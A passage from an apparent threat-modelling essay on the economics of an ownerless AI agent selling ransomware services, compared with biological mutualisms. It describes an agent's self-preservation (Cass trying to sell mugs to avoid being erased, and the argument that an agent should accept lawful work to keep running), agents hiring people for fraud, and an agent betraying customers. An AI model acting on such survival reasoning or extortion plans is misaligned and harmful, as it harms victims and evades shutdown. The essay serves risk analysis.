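|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with no other tool | 100 | 1,000 | 8% | 308 | 5% |
| Established group with its own staff | 40 | 1,000 | 2% | Less than nothing | Leaves at any x |
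| State-protected group | 40 | 100 | 20% | 154 | Leaves at any x |

Novices look like the most loyal customers, but those with no alternative to the provider may be rare. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, told CBS News (*AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*) that people without technical skill can now tell an AI to attack a company and hold its data hostage. Inglis sits on the board of the security firm whose report he was discussing. Such people can rent ordinary AI tools instead. A novice would also have to give the provider the most evidence against himself, which makes his x higher than other customers'.

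A provider that knew the customer had no alternative could charge him more. If x were 5%, he would keep paying until the price reached 50. But at that price staying is worth nothing to him, so he would inform on the provider for almost any reward. To keep him from taking a reward worth 200, the provider could charge no more than about 30. It would therefore have to leave its most dependent customers some of the profit to keep them from informing.

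An established group gains less because it has its own people and tools. The Gentlemen, for example, maintain programs that their affiliates can use to disable a victim's security software, according to Help Net Security. Such a group might prefer to own the provider. Bob McArdle of TrendAI expects ransomware groups as large as Conti or LockBit to start taking over smaller ones in 2027 for their technology or affiliates, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). He was talking about human groups, but an ownerless AI might be an easier target because it would have no founders to buy out or fight.

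A group whose government protects it has less to fear from foreign police, so leaks and rewards would do little to drive it away, though a better free tool would. Its L is still above zero, since victims may be unable to pay a sanctioned group lawfully. L could also be much higher than in the table if exposure angered the government that protects the group. For example, an AI that sold to anyone might attack a bank in the group's own country for another customer, and the group could become a suspect. With an L of 1,000, the protected group would be as cautious as the established one.

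### What the agent would need people for

Agents still have trouble where a website or bank requires a human. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists passing identity checks among the main gaps in AI systems' ability to spread on their own. It was discussing GPT-5, and agents can now work for longer, but that does not give them identity documents. Qu and colleagues expect agents to avoid banks and pay in cryptocurrency for this reason.

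An AI agent called Cass had the same problem in a small public experiment. The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave it an email account, social media and a payment card for about two weeks. When they asked it to buy 50 paperclips, it could not get past the checks that keep out bots, and it ran up more than $100 in AI costs, according to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026).

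An agent could hire people for such tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied 303 tasks posted on RentAHuman, a public website where AI agents can hire people and hold their pay in escrow. Posters submitted 99 of the tasks through software connections rather than the web page. The median pay was $25 per worker. Some posters wanted help with fraud. Eight tasks involved creating accounts or misusing credentials, at a median of $13, and four involved the worker lending an identity, at a median of $60 an hour.

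Those 99 tasks may not have come from an AI acting alone, because a person can use the same connections. Workers could not tell either, since the site labelled the poster of 300 of the tasks as human. There is also little sign that the posters got what they wanted. Only 37 tasks were marked complete, and 35 of those had no record of a worker filling the job. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* now claims more than 787,000 profiles, but that figure does not measure completed jobs.

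An agent that needs people does not necessarily need customers, because strangers might collect a parcel or pass an identity check. But strangers are less likely to have inside access to a particular company, and trusting them with a large ransom would be rash. The person behind the JADEPUFFER attack, for example, chose the victim and found the first credentials that the agent used, according to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*. Customers would be most valuable to an agent if, besides paying, they provided this kind of help or could be trusted with ransoms.

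### When the agent would do without customers

An agent might be better than its customers at every part of a crime and still gain by working with them. The reason is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. *Biological trade and markets* (Hammerstein and Noë, 2016) applies it to trade between species. The gain depends on how much of one task each side gives up to do more of another.

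Suppose an agent needs 10 hours to break into a company and 30 hours to do everything else, including arranging human help and collecting the money. A criminal would need 200 hours for the break-in and 40 for the rest. With 400 hours of computing a month, the agent could complete ten extortions alone or do 40 break-ins for customers who handled the rest. If every ransom is the same size, working with customers earns the agent more than working alone only if they pay it over a quarter of each ransom.

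ALPHV's old share of 20% would give the agent the equivalent of eight ransoms a month, while RansomHub's 10% would give it only four. The terms customers would trust most could therefore pay too little for an agent this capable. A clumsier agent that needed 190 hours for everything except the break-in could complete only two extortions a month alone, so it would gain from customers who paid more than 5%. The agent would depend less on customers as it got better at the human side of the work.

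The AI provider could also compete with its customers. An agent that had broken into a company for a customer would know the network and could break in again later for its own benefit. Some crimes might not need a customer. Hyperdimensional suggests that agents could search existing collections of data for affairs and other secrets, then extort the people involved.

Lawful work would be attractive to an agent even if it paid modestly, because fewer people would try to shut the agent down. If lawful work raised the agent's monthly chance of survival from 90% to 99%, a lawful profit of about $16,600 a month would be worth as much to the agent as a criminal profit of $100,000. An agent that wanted to last should therefore accept a large cut in income to switch to lawful work.

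Earning even that much is difficult. Fry's team told the agent Cass that they would switch it off and erase its memory at 9 a.m. unless its online mug shop made a sale. Cass wrote to a newspaper editor and pitched the mugs to the Science Museum in London, but sold none. Cass was only one agent with a weak product, so its failure does not show that lawful work cannot pay. Hyperdimensional expresses great uncertainty about how much honest business agents will do, partly because that depends on laws that governments have not yet written.

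An agent's need to keep running gives it a reason to value its customers, but outsiders might also exploit that need to get at the customers' secrets. Fry, posing as an engineer called George, told Cass that its memory was about to be wiped and that it could get the memory back only by disclosing everything. Cass handed over its passwords and access keys, then posted them on a public website.

### Trade without contracts in nature

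Animals, plants and bacteria also exchange services with no court to enforce the bargain. Hammerstein and Noë argue that such trade lasts only where keeping the bargain serves each side's own interests. Often it does because traders can choose their partners. Cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish, give worse service to local clients that cannot travel to another cleaner. A novice criminal who could not switch to another AI provider would be in the same position.

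A partner with more alternatives can also contribute less. In *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps*, researchers removed wasp nests and released some of their females. At least 24 of 32 newcomers and 17 of 34 low-ranking females joined or started other groups. In a second test, low-ranking wasps foraged less for their own group when they had more places to go. Criminals with more tools to choose from would likewise pay an AI provider less.

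Punishment can also keep a partner cooperating. Soybeans feed bacteria called rhizobia, which live in small root growths called nodules, in return for nitrogen. In *Host sanctions and the legume-rhizobium mutualism* (2003), Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues replaced the air around the roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen, so that the bacteria had no nitrogen to convert. The plants seem to have responded by cutting the bacteria's oxygen supply, and the bacteria reproduced about half as successfully. The results were similar whether the treatment was applied to whole plants, half root systems or single nodules.

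Some partners have come to need each other. Certain ants live in the hollow thorns of acacia trees, drink the trees' nectar and attack animals that try to eat the leaves. Hammerstein and Noë explain that these ants can no longer digest sucrose, the main sugar that other ants look for, and that the trees no longer make the defensive chemicals found in other acacias. Neither could easily go back to living alone, so a partner that cheated would also harm itself.

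### Where the comparison fails

A criminal can stop paying an AI for bad work, much as a soybean can starve root bacteria that fail to supply it with nitrogen. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* explains that each nodule usually holds a single strain of bacteria, so the plant can punish one strain without harming the rest. But an AI could sell the criminal's name to the police and still do excellent work for him, so the quality of its work would give him no reason to stop paying.

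According to *Game theory in biology*, the freedom to change partners can also make cheating more effective, because a cheat can exploit one partner after another unless the partners detect the cheating or switching is difficult. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes the same problem in markets for AI agents, which can change their names as well as their partners.

The agent's ability to change has a close and discouraging parallel in biology. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* notes that rhizobia can divide within hours, while their hosts take months or years to produce a new generation, so cheats are much more likely to arise among the bacteria. Similarly, an AI that rewrote itself every week could change faster than its customers could learn how it now behaved.

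Unlike an acacia, a criminal can foresee becoming dependent on the service and keep an alternative. He may also be able to copy the service, whereas a soybean cannot copy its bacteria and fix nitrogen itself. Hammerstein and Noë acknowledge that their models leave out force and theft. A criminal might also be offered $5 million to betray the service, an incentive that ants living on acacias don't face.

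### How dependence could form, and what would end it

Dependence could grow from small jobs that go well. After six periods without exposure, the customer who at first thinks one provider in six is careless should lower his estimate of x from 5% to about 3%, which doubles the value of staying to about 637. Meanwhile, he has not learned to do the work himself, and the agent's memory of his earlier jobs may make it more useful to him than a new provider.

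But six periods is two and a half years, longer than the 27 months ALPHV lasted. A stretch without visible trouble can also mislead a customer. Police, for example, read LockBit's records for months before its affiliates found out.

An established group could gradually become dependent on the AI by cutting its staff, much as acacias lost their own chemical defences. If the group used the AI for every break-in, it might stop replacing the people who knew how to do them, and its g would rise from 40 towards the novice's 100. It could prevent this by keeping a few skilled people, though it would have to pay them for work the AI was doing.

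The agent would usually depend less on any one customer than that customer depends on it. Research on plants and the animals that spread their seeds suggests why. *Mutualistic strategies minimize coextinction in plant–disperser networks* explains that a species can survive the loss of a partner only if it has others. A provider with 400 subscribers who all pay the same amount would lose 0.25% of its income if one left, but a provider that relies on a few large ransoms a year could lose much of its income with a single customer.

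A customer and the agent might depend on each other most if the agent lost a hidden developer. Suppose police arrested the person who had held the hosting accounts and passed the identity checks, and a large customer took over those tasks. The agent would no longer be fully ownerless, but it and the customer could each ruin the other, as in Schelling's kidnapping example, because the customer could shut the service down and the agent would hold a record of his crimes.

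Pressure on both sides might end the relationship rather than strengthen it. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* reports an experiment on bacteria that relied on each other for amino acids. The exchange broke down under stresses that threatened both partners, and the bacteria survived by becoming self-sufficient. Police action against hosts and customers could have a similar effect if it pushed skilled customers to build their own tools. Novices would find that harder and might stop.

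The agent could also leave its customers. Customers who paid it 10% of each ransom might be its best source of income at first, but they would no longer be worth its time if the clumsy agent in the earlier example cut the human side of an extortion from 190 hours to 30. It could then drop them and keep everything it knew about them.
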